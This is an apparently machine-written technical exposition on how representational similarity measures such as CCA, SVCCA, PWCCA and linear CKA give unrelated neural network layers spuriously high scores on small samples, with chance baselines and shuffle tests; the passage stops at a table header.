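# Spurious similarity when neural network representations are compared on finite samples

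## What a similarity score measures and why unrelated data do not score zero

Representational similarity measures are statistics for comparing the internal activity of two neural networks, or of two layers in one network. A researcher gives both networks the same inputs, records how strongly each unit in a chosen layer responds to each input, and reduces the two sets of recordings to one number, usually between 0 and 1. Neuroscientists use the same statistics to compare brain areas with one another and with artificial networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogued more than thirty such measures.

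The recordings from one layer form a representation matrix X, with one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the d units, where d is the width of the layer. The other network's matrix Y has the same inputs in the same order, but its width may differ. Units in one network have no natural counterparts in the other, so a similarity measure has to detect agreement between X and Y without a known matching between their columns.

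Several lines of research rely on these scores. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, asked whether two copies of a network that start from different random weights (different "seeds") learn the same features. In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that models come to represent the world alike as they grow, even when one model handles images and the other text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, dispute the part of the evidence that consisted of scores rising with model size. In model fingerprinting, where an investigator tries to establish that one language model derives from another, a high score commonly counts as evidence of similar representations, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026). These arguments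 all depend on unrelated networks scoring low, which they often do not when there are few inputs and many units.

### The measures

In the formulas below, every column of X and Y has had its mean over the inputs subtracted.

Canonical correlation analysis works on columns. Choose a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y so that the two correlate as strongly as possible, and call that correlation ρ₁. Then look for the next best pair among weighted sums that are uncorrelated with those already found, and so on until the narrower table runs out of columns. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2025), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, also give a geometric reading. Each column is an arrow in n-dimensional space, the columns of one table span a flat subspace, and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. The usual summary is the mean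 square, with d the smaller of the two widths:

R² = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_d²) / d

Two variants are meant to give unimportant directions less weight than important ones. SVCCA first discards the low-variance directions of each table, keeping enough to explain a fixed share of the variance (usually 99%), and then averages the canonical correlations of the c directions that remain, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_c) / c. PWCCA keeps all directions and takes a weighted average of their correlations, Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. The weight αᵢ is the sum of the absolute dot products between the i-th weighted sum and the columns of X, so a direction counts for more if many units of X line up with it.

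The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, starts from rows instead. Take the dot product of every input with every other input in X, do the same in Y, and measure how far the two tables of similarities vary together. Kornblith and colleagues show that for dot products this equals a sum over pairs of units:

HSIC(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (n − 1)²

Here ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries, so linear HSIC adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. Its size depends on the scale of the activations. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) removes that dependence:

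CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is older and comes from neuroscience. It lists the dissimilarities between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of different inputs in each table and correlates the two lists:

RSA = corr(v(D_X), v(D_Y))

where D_X is the table of dissimilarities and v writes its lower half as one long list. The choice of dissimilarity and of correlation varies between laboratories. For one common choice the difference from CKA is small: Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proves that RSA on squared Euclidean distances gives exactly linear CKA once one centres the two distance tables and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them.

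Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) drops distances altogether and asks only which inputs lie close together. If N_X(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in X, then

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

### Which changes leave a score unchanged

Two tables of activations can differ entry by entry and still hold what most people would call the same representation. One may be a rotated copy of the other, or a copy with all activations doubled. The measures differ in which of these changes affect the score. "Yes" in the table of measures means that the score stays the same when either representation is changed in that way.

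| Measure | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared canonical correlation | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the same directions survive the cut |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no |
| Linear HSIC | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| RSA | depends on the dissimilarity | yes | no, for the usual dissimilarities |
| mKNN with cosine similarity | yes | yes | no |

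PWCCA fails under rotation because its weights add up absolute values over individual units, and that sum changes when the axes turn.

The last column matters most for small samples. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score with a "yes" there, meaning that invertible linear maps leave it unchanged, gives the same result for every full-rank representation whose width is at least n. If a table has at least as many columns as rows and its rows are linearly independent, some invertible map turns it exactly into any other such table of the same size, so replacing one with the other cannot change the score. Convolutional image networks easily reach this width because they have a copy of each unit at every position in the image, and some of their layers have more units than the training set has examples. There is still a decent argument for wanting a "yes" in this column, because the next layer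 of a network can undo any invertible linear map, so the map need not alter what the network does.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" describes a practical test using ten image networks of identical design, trained from different seeds. For each layer of one network, the test finds the layer of another network with the highest similarity score. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the mean squared canonical correlation, 11.1% for PWCCA and at best 15.1% for SVCCA. In Transformers, with 75,804 word tokens as inputs, all the measures did reasonably well, so the image results don't show that canonical correlations fail in general. The test also doesn't establish how to interpret a low CKA score, because it depends only on which layer scores highest. A measure could pass even if it added a large amount to the score of every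 pair of layers, related or not.

### One column per model

Spurious similarity is easiest to see when each network has a single unit, so that X and Y are single columns of n numbers, x and y. The only canonical correlation is then the absolute value of the ordinary correlation r, so the mean squared canonical correlation is r². Linear CKA becomes (x·y)² / ((x·x)(y·y)), which also equals r².

If the two columns are independent draws from a normal distribution, they are unrelated, but the expected value of r² is still 1/(n − 1). That is 1 for 2 inputs, 0.1 for 11, and 0.001 for 1,001.

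For two unrelated columns x and y, each with one value per input, r² averages 1/(n − 1) over n inputs. Subtracting a column's mean leaves only n − 1 free dimensions, because the last entry follows from the others. The correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the two centered columns, treated as vectors in that space. If we rotate the axes so that x lies along the first one and scale y to length 1, r² is the first of y's n − 1 squared coordinates. These squared coordinates add up to 1, and since y points in a random direction, each averages 1/(n − 1). With two inputs, only one dimension is left, so the vectors must lie on the same line and any data give a perfect score, which is the smallest instance of the Kornblith theorem.

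Correlations between unrelated units average zero, but the score squares them, so accidental correlations of +0.3 and −0.3 add up instead of canceling. Keeping the sign would not solve this, because a unit that responds to darkness carries the same information as one that responds to brightness, and a score that is unchanged by rotation has to treat them the same.

Expanding the square also shows where the excess comes from. (x·y)² is a sum over pairs of inputs i and j of the terms xᵢyᵢxⱼyⱼ. For unrelated data with mean zero, the terms with two different inputs average out, but the terms that pair an input with itself are xᵢ²yᵢ², which are never negative. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) traces the upward bias of HSIC to these self-comparisons. Debiased CKA leaves them out, so it can fall below zero; *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures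 in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives its range as −1 to 1. The usual form of RSA avoids this particular problem without correction. It correlates values for pairs of different inputs only, and its average over all shuffles of one table's inputs is exactly zero.

RSA without centring can give uncorrelated responses a positive score for a different reason, and collecting more data does not fix it. Suppose one unit responds to three inputs with −1, 0 and 1, and another with 1, −2 and 1. Their correlation and linear CKA are both zero. The squared distances between the inputs (first and second, second and third, first and third) are 1, 1, 4 for one unit and 9, 9, 0 for the other, and the cosine between those lists is 1/3. Because distances are never negative, the cosine cannot be negative either. Williams reports that no arrangement of three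 points in a plane brings the score below 1/3.

For unrelated data, HSIC increases with the number of units. Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated units with unit variance, the sum of squared covariances has expected value d_x·d_y/(n − 1), where d_x and d_y are the two widths. Each pair of units contributes 1/(n − 1) on average, and these contributions cannot cancel because they are squares. After CKA's division, the effect of the widths is less obvious. The expected mKNN score does not depend on the widths. If the neighbours in one network are unrelated to those in the other, each of the n − 1 other inputs is equally likely to be among the k neighbours, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

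### Three questions behind one number

A reader who sees a reported CKA of 0.4 between two models may want to know whether the score is higher than expected by chance, how similar the models are over all the inputs they might receive, or whether they are about as similar as two models that everyone agrees are alike. The score alone is seldom enough to answer all three questions.

In the one-column case, the size of r² alone does not show whether a relation is real, because the chance level depends on the number of inputs. With 1,001 inputs, an r² of 0.02 is twenty times the chance average, and unrelated columns would reach it less than once in 100,000 tries. The relation is almost certainly real but weak, since one unit accounts for only 2% of the variance of the other. With 11 inputs, even a true r² of 0.2 would usually be indistinguishable from noise.

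The size of a similarity refers to its population value, the score one would get from unlimited data. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so no formula applied to a finite sample gives the right value on average in every case. Debiased CKA has only the weaker property of averaging about zero for unrelated data. Xiong and colleagues also note that if the units are treated as a sample too, the value CKA approaches can depend on whether inputs and units grow together or one after the other. They propose instead estimating the squared distance between the two similarity structures, which can be done without bias but gives a number that changes with the scale of the activations.

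The formula does not show how a score compares with that of a known case, and Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that representational similarity has no ground-truth scale. A score of 0.4 between two models looks low if two seeds of one architecture score 0.95 on the same inputs, but it looks like near-identity if those seeds score 0.45. Making this comparison requires measuring the reference pair with the same inputs and the same estimator, which papers that report only a bare score have usually not done.

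### Where the errors come from

The error of an estimate comes from bias, the difference between its average and the true value, and variance, the scatter around that average. For two unrelated columns with 11 inputs, r² has a bias of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, and it exceeds 0.36 roughly one time in twenty. Averaging over many pairs of models reduces the scatter but not the bias, so a smooth curve with narrow error bars does little to rule out spurious similarity.

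More inputs reduce both kinds of error if the inputs are a fair sample. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), the error shrinks as the sample grows under uniform sampling, but under biased sampling the score converges to a different value. For example, if half the photos in a collection are of dogs, the score converges, as the collection grows, to how similarly two networks represent a population of photos with that same proportion of dogs.

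The units can also be a sample. A researcher can read out every unit in an artificial network, but a brain recording captures only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a region. Having few neurons tends to make the similarity score too low, whereas having few inputs tends to make it too high. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, held the inputs fixed and showed that with few recorded neurons both canonical correlations and CKA underestimate the similarity of the full populations, because the main directions of the sample differ from those of the population. For CKA, the same effect can be seen in the denominator, where HSIC(X, X) is too large because it pairs each neuron with itself. A study with few inputs and few neurons therefore has errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

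Selecting among layers adds a separate error. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model should match which layer of another, so they compare every pair and often report the highest score, the layer maximum. If 100 independent comparisons of unrelated columns each have a 5% chance of scoring above 0.36, at least one will do so more than 99% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than the nominal number, but deeper models still provide more chances for a high score. Larger models are usually both deeper and wider, and both properties raise their spurious scores.

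### Shuffling the rows

The score expected by chance in a particular comparison can be estimated without a formula for the bias, by shuffling the rows of Y while leaving X alone. This breaks the pairing of inputs between X and Y but preserves each table's width, variances and correlations among its own units. Recomputing the score for each of a few hundred shuffles gives the permutation null, and the mean of these scores is the chance baseline. If b of K shuffles score at least as high as the real pairing, the p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1). With the 200 shuffles that Gröger and colleagues used in their simulations, it cannot fall below about 0.005.

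In the one-column example, the average of r² over all possible orderings is exactly 1/(n − 1) for any two columns that are not constant, whether or not the data are normally distributed. With two inputs, both orderings give a score of 1, so the p-value is 1 and the perfect score is no evidence that the columns are related.

Murphy and colleagues recommend two controls for brain data, shuffled rows and purely random numbers. Shuffling is the stricter control because random numbers lack the internal structure of real recordings, which can itself raise the score. When the reported score is the highest across layers, each shuffle has to reorder the rows the same way in every layer and then repeat the search for the highest score.

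Shuffling assumes that, if the two networks were unrelated, every pairing of rows would be as likely as the real one. Frames from the same video violate this assumption because neighbouring frames resemble each other in both networks. Gröger and colleagues advise restricted shuffles that keep such groups intact. Even a valid test can only show whether the similarity is greater than expected by chance. Given enough images, two image networks that share only a response to overall brightness would score higher with the real pairing than with any of the shuffles.

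## Canonical correlations between two unrelated datasets

When each network has one unit, unrelated data have an average score of 1/(n − 1), which is negligible for a thousand inputs. But a layer usually has hundreds or thousands of units, and canonical correlation analysis searches all weighted sums of them, so it finds much larger accidental correlations. Statisticians worked out the size of these correlations for normally distributed data long before anyone applied the method to neural networks. Below, X and Y are unrelated tables with p and q columns, where p ≤ q.

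### The average of the squared correlations

The columns of X span a p-dimensional subspace and those of Y a q-dimensional one, both within the (n − 1)-dimensional space of centred columns. If the p vectors of an orthonormal basis for X's subspace are projected onto Y's subspace, the squared lengths of the projections add up to the sum of the squared canonical correlations. Kornblith and colleagues write this sum as ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖², where the columns of Q_X and Q_Y are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces.

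If the tables are unrelated, each of the p vectors points in a random direction relative to Y's subspace. Rotate the axes so that the first q of them span that subspace. As in the one-column case, each squared coordinate averages 1/(n − 1), so the q coordinates inside Y's subspace contribute q/(n − 1). Adding up over the p vectors and dividing by p gives

E[R²] = q / (n − 1)

The average score does not depend on the smaller layer's width. Two unrelated layers of 250 units, compared on 1,000 inputs, score 0.25 on average. An unrelated pair with 10 and 500 units scores 0.5 on the same number of inputs. The same formula describes overfitting in ordinary regression, where q irrelevant predictors explain a share q/(n − 1) of the variance of any column.

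As with single columns, the average of R² over all shuffles of Y's rows is known exactly. It is q/(n − 1) for any two tables with linearly independent columns, whether or not the data are normal. For normal data, R² also varies little around this average. With 1,000 inputs and 250 units on each side, the average is about 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.001, so a score of 0.26 would be clear evidence of a relation, even though 0.25 would be no evidence.

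### How far the individual correlations spread

The single correlations lie far from their average. Kenneth Wachter derived their limiting distribution in 1980. Let n, p and q all grow while a = p/n and b = q/n stay fixed, with a + b below 1. The histogram of the squared canonical correlations then settles on the curve

f(x) = √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πa · x(1 − x))

between the two edges

λ± = (√(a(1 − b)) ± √(b(1 − a)))²

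and is zero elsewhere. For a = b = 0.25 the lower edge is 0 and the upper edge is 0.75. The largest canonical correlation is therefore close to √0.75, or 0.87, when no relation is present, and about 43% of the correlations exceed 0.5. Bykhovskaya and Gorin attach a warning to this result for anyone who applies the method to real data: squared correlations well above zero do not show that two high-dimensional datasets depend on each other.

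The formula depends only on p, q and n. Correlations among the columns of one table have no effect, because applying an invertible linear map to those columns does not change the subspace they span. A researcher can therefore compute the chance level before looking at any activations. A layer with 1,000 units also counts as 1,000-dimensional, even if ten directions carry nearly all its variance.

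The Wachter curve fits some real data well. Bykhovskaya and Gorin compared 521 weeks of returns for 80 "cyclical" stocks, which follow the state of the economy, and 80 "defensive" ones. For data of this size, the formula puts the curve's upper edge at a squared correlation of 0.52, or a correlation of 0.72. Nearly all the squared correlations followed the curve, but three were clearly to the right of it. Those three are the evidence that the two groups of stocks move together, since unrelated returns would also have produced the rest of the histogram.

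### Correlations of exactly 1

Two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space always share a line. Similarly, a p-dimensional and a q-dimensional subspace of an (n − 1)-dimensional space share at least p + q − (n − 1) dimensions when that number is positive, and each shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1. Two unrelated layers of 600 units, compared on 1,000 inputs, therefore have 201 perfect correlations out of 600.

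Once q alone reaches n − 1, Y's subspace fills the whole space, so all p correlations equal 1, however narrow X is and whatever the networks compute. Similarly, a regression with as many free predictors as data points fits any target perfectly.

### A test for the largest correlation

The Wachter law describes the histogram as a whole, and moving one correlation out of 250 hardly changes a histogram. To judge whether the largest one is surprising, a researcher needs its own distribution. Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate Analysis and Jacobi Ensembles*, supplied a usable approximation. Take the log-odds of the largest squared correlation, W = log(ρ₁² / (1 − ρ₁²)), subtract μ and divide by σ. For unrelated normal data the result approximately follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, a fixed skewed curve that plays the part for largest eigenvalues that the normal curve plays for averages. With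 centred columns the constants are

sin²(γ/2) = (p − ½)/(n − 2) and sin²(φ/2) = (q − ½)/(n − 2)

μ = 2 log tan((φ + γ)/2)

σ³ = 16 / ((n − 2)² sin²(φ + γ) sin φ sin γ)

For 1,000 inputs and 250 units on each side, both angles are 60 degrees, μ is log 3 and σ is about 0.031. Half of all unrelated pairs then have a top correlation above 0.862, one in twenty above 0.869 and one in a hundred above 0.873. A top correlation of 0.86 would therefore be typical of unrelated datasets, but 0.88 would be strong evidence of a relation.

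The approximation holds up in small samples. In 10,000 simulated datasets with 50 inputs and widths of 5 and 10, Johnstone found that the nominal 5% test had a false positive rate of 4.5%. With six inputs and widths of 2 and 2, the rate was 3.4%, so the test is conservative. In large samples, the data need not be normal, since Bykhovskaya and Gorin cite later proofs by Han and colleagues and by Yang that extend the limit to other distributions. Independence between inputs matters more. For a related test for small widths, Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn that one can relax this assumption only slightly, which rules out successive frames of a video.

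The test rejects chance as an explanation if even one weighted sum in one network correlates strongly enough with a weighted sum in the other, so a significant result is a poor measure of how much the two networks share.

### When a real relation disappears in the noise

Chance correlations can also hide a real one. Suppose that exactly one direction in X has a true correlation ρ with one direction in Y, and that everything else is unrelated. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical Correlation Coefficients of High-Dimensional Gaussian Vectors*, proved that the outcome turns on a threshold:

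ρ_c² = √( ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b)) )

If ρ² is at or below ρ_c², the largest squared correlation in the sample converges to λ₊, exactly as it would with no relation at all. If ρ² is above the threshold, the largest squared correlation separates from the rest and converges to

ρ²(1 − a + a/ρ²)(1 − b + b/ρ²)

With a = b = 0.25, the threshold is a squared correlation of 1/3, or a correlation of 0.58. If two networks shared a feature with a true correlation of 0.5, the top canonical correlation would still be about 0.87, the same as for unrelated networks. Collecting more inputs for the same two layers helps because it lowers a and b.

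Bao and colleagues simulated two datasets of widths 500 and 1,000, with 5,000 samples. They planted four shared directions with squared correlations of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.16. At these sizes, a squared correlation must exceed about 0.17 to stand out from the noise. Over 1,000 repetitions, the three stronger signals had squared sample correlations near 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54. The fourth, whose true correlation was 0.4 before squaring, came out at 0.50, at the edge of the noise.

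Even when a true signal is detectable, its sample correlation is too high. In the running example, a true correlation of 0.71 appears as 0.88. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show how to invert the formula to estimate the true value. They also give the angle between the estimated direction and the true one, which is about 41 degrees here. Anyone who interprets the top canonical directions as shared features, instead of just averaging their correlations, is therefore interpreting directions far from the true ones.

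The next table gives the limiting values for two layers of equal width. The last column is the threshold, expressed as a correlation.

| Width divided by inputs | Mean squared correlation by chance | Mean correlation by chance | Largest correlation by chance | A single shared correlation must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
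| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Keeping the largest chance correlation below 0.1 takes about 400 inputs per unit, or roughly 200,000 inputs for a layer of 512 units.

Below the threshold, a test based on the canonical correlations can still do somewhat better than guessing when the data are normal, but it cannot approach certainty however large the sample grows at fixed a and b. Bykhovskaya and Gorin describe this result, which is due to Johnstone and Onatski (2020). Methods that assume more, for instance that only a few units take part in the shared direction, may do better if the assumption is right.

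Two neural networks trained on the same task probably share many directions, some strongly and some weakly, rather than just one. If the number of shared directions grows in proportion to the width, the Wachter law no longer describes the histogram. The mean squared correlation is then the more sensitive statistic, because many weak relations together shift it and it varies very little by chance. Estimating the true correlations from the sample is harder in this case, and Bykhovskaya and Gorin know of no established optimal procedure for it.

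### SVCCA

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced canonical correlations for comparing trained networks. They removed low-variance directions before applying CCA because plain CCA treats a direction of pure noise like any other.

The cut lowers the chance level. It selects directions in each table without reference to the other, so two unrelated normal tables behave afterwards like narrower unrelated tables. If it keeps 50 of 250 directions in each, on 1,000 inputs, the mean squared correlation expected by chance falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The number of directions removed depends on the data, and a layer with evenly spread variance loses almost none. The formula in the appendix of *SVCCA* applies the 99% rule to the sum of the singular values instead of the sum of their squares, which is the variance, and therefore keeps more directions.

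A second choice in SVCCA has the opposite effect and raises the chance level. SVCCA averages the correlations without squaring them, and squaring would shrink the small ones. In the running example without a cut, the chance level is 0.44 for the mean correlation and 0.25 for the mean squared correlation.

Raghu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In a layer of 512 units, they found that 25 SVCCA directions were enough for nearly the full accuracy of the network. Matching that accuracy took far more units when they picked units at random or picked the most active ones. Chance correlations do not threaten this result, because the researchers measured accuracy after projecting the layer onto the SVCCA directions.

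The other conclusion was that networks settle from the bottom up: layers near the input reach their final form early in training and later layers follow. Here the evidence is a similarity score between each layer during training and the same layer at the end, so the chance level matters. It depends on how one turns a convolutional layer into a table. Such a layer has c channels, each with a copy of the same unit at every one of h × w positions. Raghu and colleagues describe two ways to arrange it:

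- For two versions of the same layer, every position in every image becomes a row, and the table has c columns.
- For different layers, every image is one row, and the table has h × w × c columns.

For a layer with 8 × 8 positions and 64 channels, 10,000 images give a matrix of 640,000 rows and 64 columns if each position is a separate row. The mean squared canonical correlation expected by chance is then 0.0001. This figure is too low because positions within an image are not independent, but counting only one independent sample per image still gives at most about 0.006. If each image is a single row instead, the matrix has 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns, and the mean square expected by chance is 0.41.

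With positions as rows, as Raghu and colleagues recommend for this comparison, chance cannot explain the bottom-up pattern, in which layers near the input finish training first. The convolutional layers near the input have almost no chance similarity. A fully connected layer of 512 units near the output has a mean chance correlation of up to 0.09 on the training images or 0.19 on the test images, which would make the late layers look finished too soon. With positions as columns, wide early layers would have scored high before any training. Raghu and colleagues also had evidence that does not rely on the score. When they stopped updating the lower layers partway through training, accuracy on new images improved.

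For comparisons between architectures, a Fourier transform was applied to each channel to save computing time. The transform splits the calculation into separate blocks of c channels. This also reduces the chance level from about hwc/n to about c/n, because each block has far fewer columns.

### PWCCA and the similarity of wide networks

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) replaced the cut with the weights of PWCCA. They applied the measure to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In these networks too, the layers nearest the input settled first during training. The networks' internal state varied greatly over a sequence, even after allowing for linear maps.

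Weighting does not lower the chance level. If Y is unrelated normal data, the directions of X that happen to correlate best with it are random directions within X's subspace. The variance along such a direction is independent of its correlation, so the expected weighted average equals the plain average, 0.44 in the running example. This holds whether the weights add up a direction's dot products with the units or, as in the definition of Gröger and colleagues, its absolute values over the inputs. Concentrating the weight on a few directions only makes the average more variable. The weights are useful when the high-variance directions contain a real relation and the low-variance ones contain noise.

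Kornblith and colleagues found a closely related measure that makes PWCCA's behaviour easier to understand. It squares both the correlations and the dot products in the weights, which gives the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. For unrelated data, this share is again q/(n − 1) on average.

Morcos and colleagues also reported that two wide networks trained from different seeds score higher than two narrow ones. Unrelated networks would show the same trend, since the chance level rises with width when the number of inputs is fixed. How much of the finding this could explain depends again on how the table is arranged. Consider a layer with 8 × 8 positions, 10,000 images, and channel numbers that grow from 64 to 1,024. If positions are columns, the width grows from 4,096 to 65,536. The mean squared correlation expected by chance starts at 0.41 and reaches 1 long before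 the largest width, so the whole trend could be spurious. If positions are rows, the chance value stays below 0.002, or at most about 0.10 if each image counts as one sample. PWCCA averages unsquared correlations, so its chance scores are higher, but even the 0.10 figure corresponds to only about 0.27, and a rise from there towards 1 would have to be mostly real.

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the experiment with linear CKA on the CIFAR-10 test images and again found that similarity rises with width, approaching 1. This is only partial confirmation, because plug-in CKA is also biased upward. More persuasively, networks generally resembled others of their own width more than they resembled the widest network. Chance similarity would be highest with the widest network, since the score of two unrelated layers rises when either gets wider. The finding that wide networks are more alike is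 therefore probably correct, although the size of the effect is uncertain without a chance baseline for each width.

### Why invariance fails at width n

The perfect correlations at large width are a special case of Kornblith and colleagues' theorem on scores that invertible linear maps leave unchanged. An invertible linear map can turn one wide table into another. Let X and Z be two tables with n linearly independent rows and at least n columns. Adding rows to each until both are square and invertible gives X′ and Z′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Z′ is then invertible, and XA = Z.

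PWCCA falls outside the theorem but fails at the same width: when every correlation equals 1, so does every weighted average of them.

Kornblith and colleagues also argue for changing the measure, not just adding inputs, on grounds that would apply even with unlimited data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along directions of large variance, and networks trained from different seeds have similar largest principal components. A score that ignores the scale of directions gives the same value to two networks that match only along their highest-variance directions and to two that match only along their lowest-variance ones. This argument is about what similarity should mean, and someone who cares only about which information a later layer could extract may reasonably reject it.

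Their layer-matching test bears on both arguments, and linear CKA passed it almost perfectly. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would succeed 11.1% of the time, and neither the mean squared canonical correlation nor PWCCA did better than guessing. The plain mean correlation was correct 1.4% of the time, far worse than guessing, which suggests that its errors were systematic. Linear regression was correct 45.4% of the time. SVCCA did not reveal the layer structure at any cut-off.

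The chance level formula suggests an explanation for these failures. The theorem itself does not explain them, because every layer has fewer units than the number of training images, 50,000. If every position counts as a unit, the first two layers have 16,384 units each and the last two convolutional layers have 2,304 each. One of these late layers therefore has a chance mean square of 0.05 with its true counterpart but 0.33 with either of the first two layers, which gives the wrong, wider layer a large advantage. Chance may not be the only reason, since a wide layer may also really contain most of what a narrow one represents.

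All layers of a transformer have the same width, so every pair has the same chance level. Kornblith and colleagues read the activations at four points within each of 12 sublayers. Mean squared canonical correlation matched sublayers correctly between 87.8% and 95.3% of the time, and linear CKA between 73.6% and 95.6%. Canonical correlation did better at three of the four points. Its poor results on images are therefore probably due in large part to the unequal widths and the number of inputs.

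Linear CKA avoids the collapse at width n because it weights each pair of directions by their variance. Kornblith and colleagues show that if every direction of a table has the same variance in the sample, linear CKA equals the mean squared canonical correlation times √(p/q). For unrelated data it then averages √(pq)/(n − 1), which is 0.25 for two layers of 250 units on 1,000 inputs, the same as the average for the mean squared canonical correlation. How much CKA reduces spurious similarity on a small sample therefore depends on how unequal the variances are.

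## CKA between random matrices

Linear CKA does not collapse at width n, but it can still score unrelated data far above zero, as Murphy and colleagues showed with pure noise. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of independent standard normal draws with other noise matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. For each pair they computed plug-in CKA, debiased CKA and the modified RV coefficient, a statistic from bioinformatics that also leaves out self-comparisons. Plug-in CKA rose with the number of columns, while the other two stayed close to zero at every size.

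For two noise matrices with n rows and with p and q columns, the expected plug-in score is close to √(pq / ((n + p)(n + q))). In this experiment, one matrix always has 1,024 columns, and the expected score is 0.07 when the other has 10 columns, 0.50 when it has 1,024 and 0.71 when it has 250,000. Murphy and colleagues conclude that random data can drive plug-in CKA to its maximum, but this requires both matrices to be wide. With one matrix fixed at 1,024 columns, the expected score cannot pass 0.71, whereas two unrelated matrices of 250,000 columns each would score 0.996.

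### How self-comparisons raise the score

In each of the two n × n tables of dot products, the diagonal entries are the dot products of each input's representation with itself. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 independent units of variance 1, a diagonal entry is a sum of 1,024 squares, or about 1,024. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of 1,024 products with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is only 32.

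HSIC multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. Off the diagonal, the two entries have opposite signs as often as matching ones, so their products average zero. On the diagonal, both entries are always close to +1,024 because they compare an input with itself. The diagonal products are therefore all positive, and they add up to about 1,024³ instead of cancelling.

CKA divides this sum by the sum from multiplying a table with itself. In that second sum, the off-diagonal products are squares, so they cannot cancel. About a million of them contribute 1,024 each, adding another 1,024³. The score is therefore 1,024³ / (2 × 1,024³), or 0.5.

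In general, n diagonal entries of size d contribute nd² to both sums, and about n² off-diagonal entries contribute n²d to the second one only:

chance CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 200 inputs and 4,096 units, the result is 0.95. More inputs help because the off-diagonal entries multiply faster than the diagonal ones.

### The exact chance baseline

This calculation assumes equal variance in all directions, which real activations do not have. An identity from Kornblith and colleagues leads to a formula for any two tables. Write λᵢ for the variance along the i-th principal component of X, μⱼ for the variance along the j-th principal component of Y, and rᵢⱼ for the correlation between the two components. Then

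CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼrᵢⱼ² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²)

Shuffling the rows of Y changes only the correlations. Each of them is a correlation between two single columns, and for single columns r² averages exactly 1/(n − 1) over all orderings. The chance baseline is therefore

E[CKA] = √(ν_X · ν_Y) / (n − 1), with ν = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The quantity ν is the effective dimension, or participation ratio. It equals k if k directions share the variance equally and the others have none. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *From Plato to Aristotle* by working through the diagonal and off-diagonal entries. The result needs no assumption about the distribution of the data, and a researcher can compute it from the two tables of activations without running any shuffles.

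For normal data with equal variances, the general formula reduces to the earlier one. Variances that are equal in the population differ in a finite sample, so ν is less than d, at about (n − 1)d/(n + d). For 250 units and 1,000 inputs, ν is about 200, which gives a chance CKA of 0.20. The figure of 0.25 given above for the same layer, in the discussion of canonical correlations, applies only if the directions are rescaled to have exactly equal variance in the sample.

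Bavaud (2022), in *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration*, also derived the variance. There the null distribution comes from rotating one set of points in every possible way instead of shuffling its inputs. The mean is the same, and the variance is

2(n − 1 − ν_X)(n − 1 − ν_Y) / ((n − 2)(n − 1)²(n + 1))

CKA between two 1,024 by 1,024 noise matrices has a standard deviation of 0.0007. With 200 inputs and 4,096 units, the mean is 0.953 and the standard deviation is 0.0003, so nearly every pair of unrelated matrices of that size has a CKA between 0.952 and 0.954.

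When a few directions dominate both tables, the null distribution also has a long right tail, which Bavaud corrects for. At a skewness of 1, for example, the correction raises the 5% significance threshold from 1.64 to about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

### Effective dimension instead of width

For normal data with unequal variances, the formula d/(n + d) still holds if we replace d with the population's effective dimension. The table gives this baseline for two layers of equal effective dimension.

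| Inputs | Effective dimension 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4,096 |
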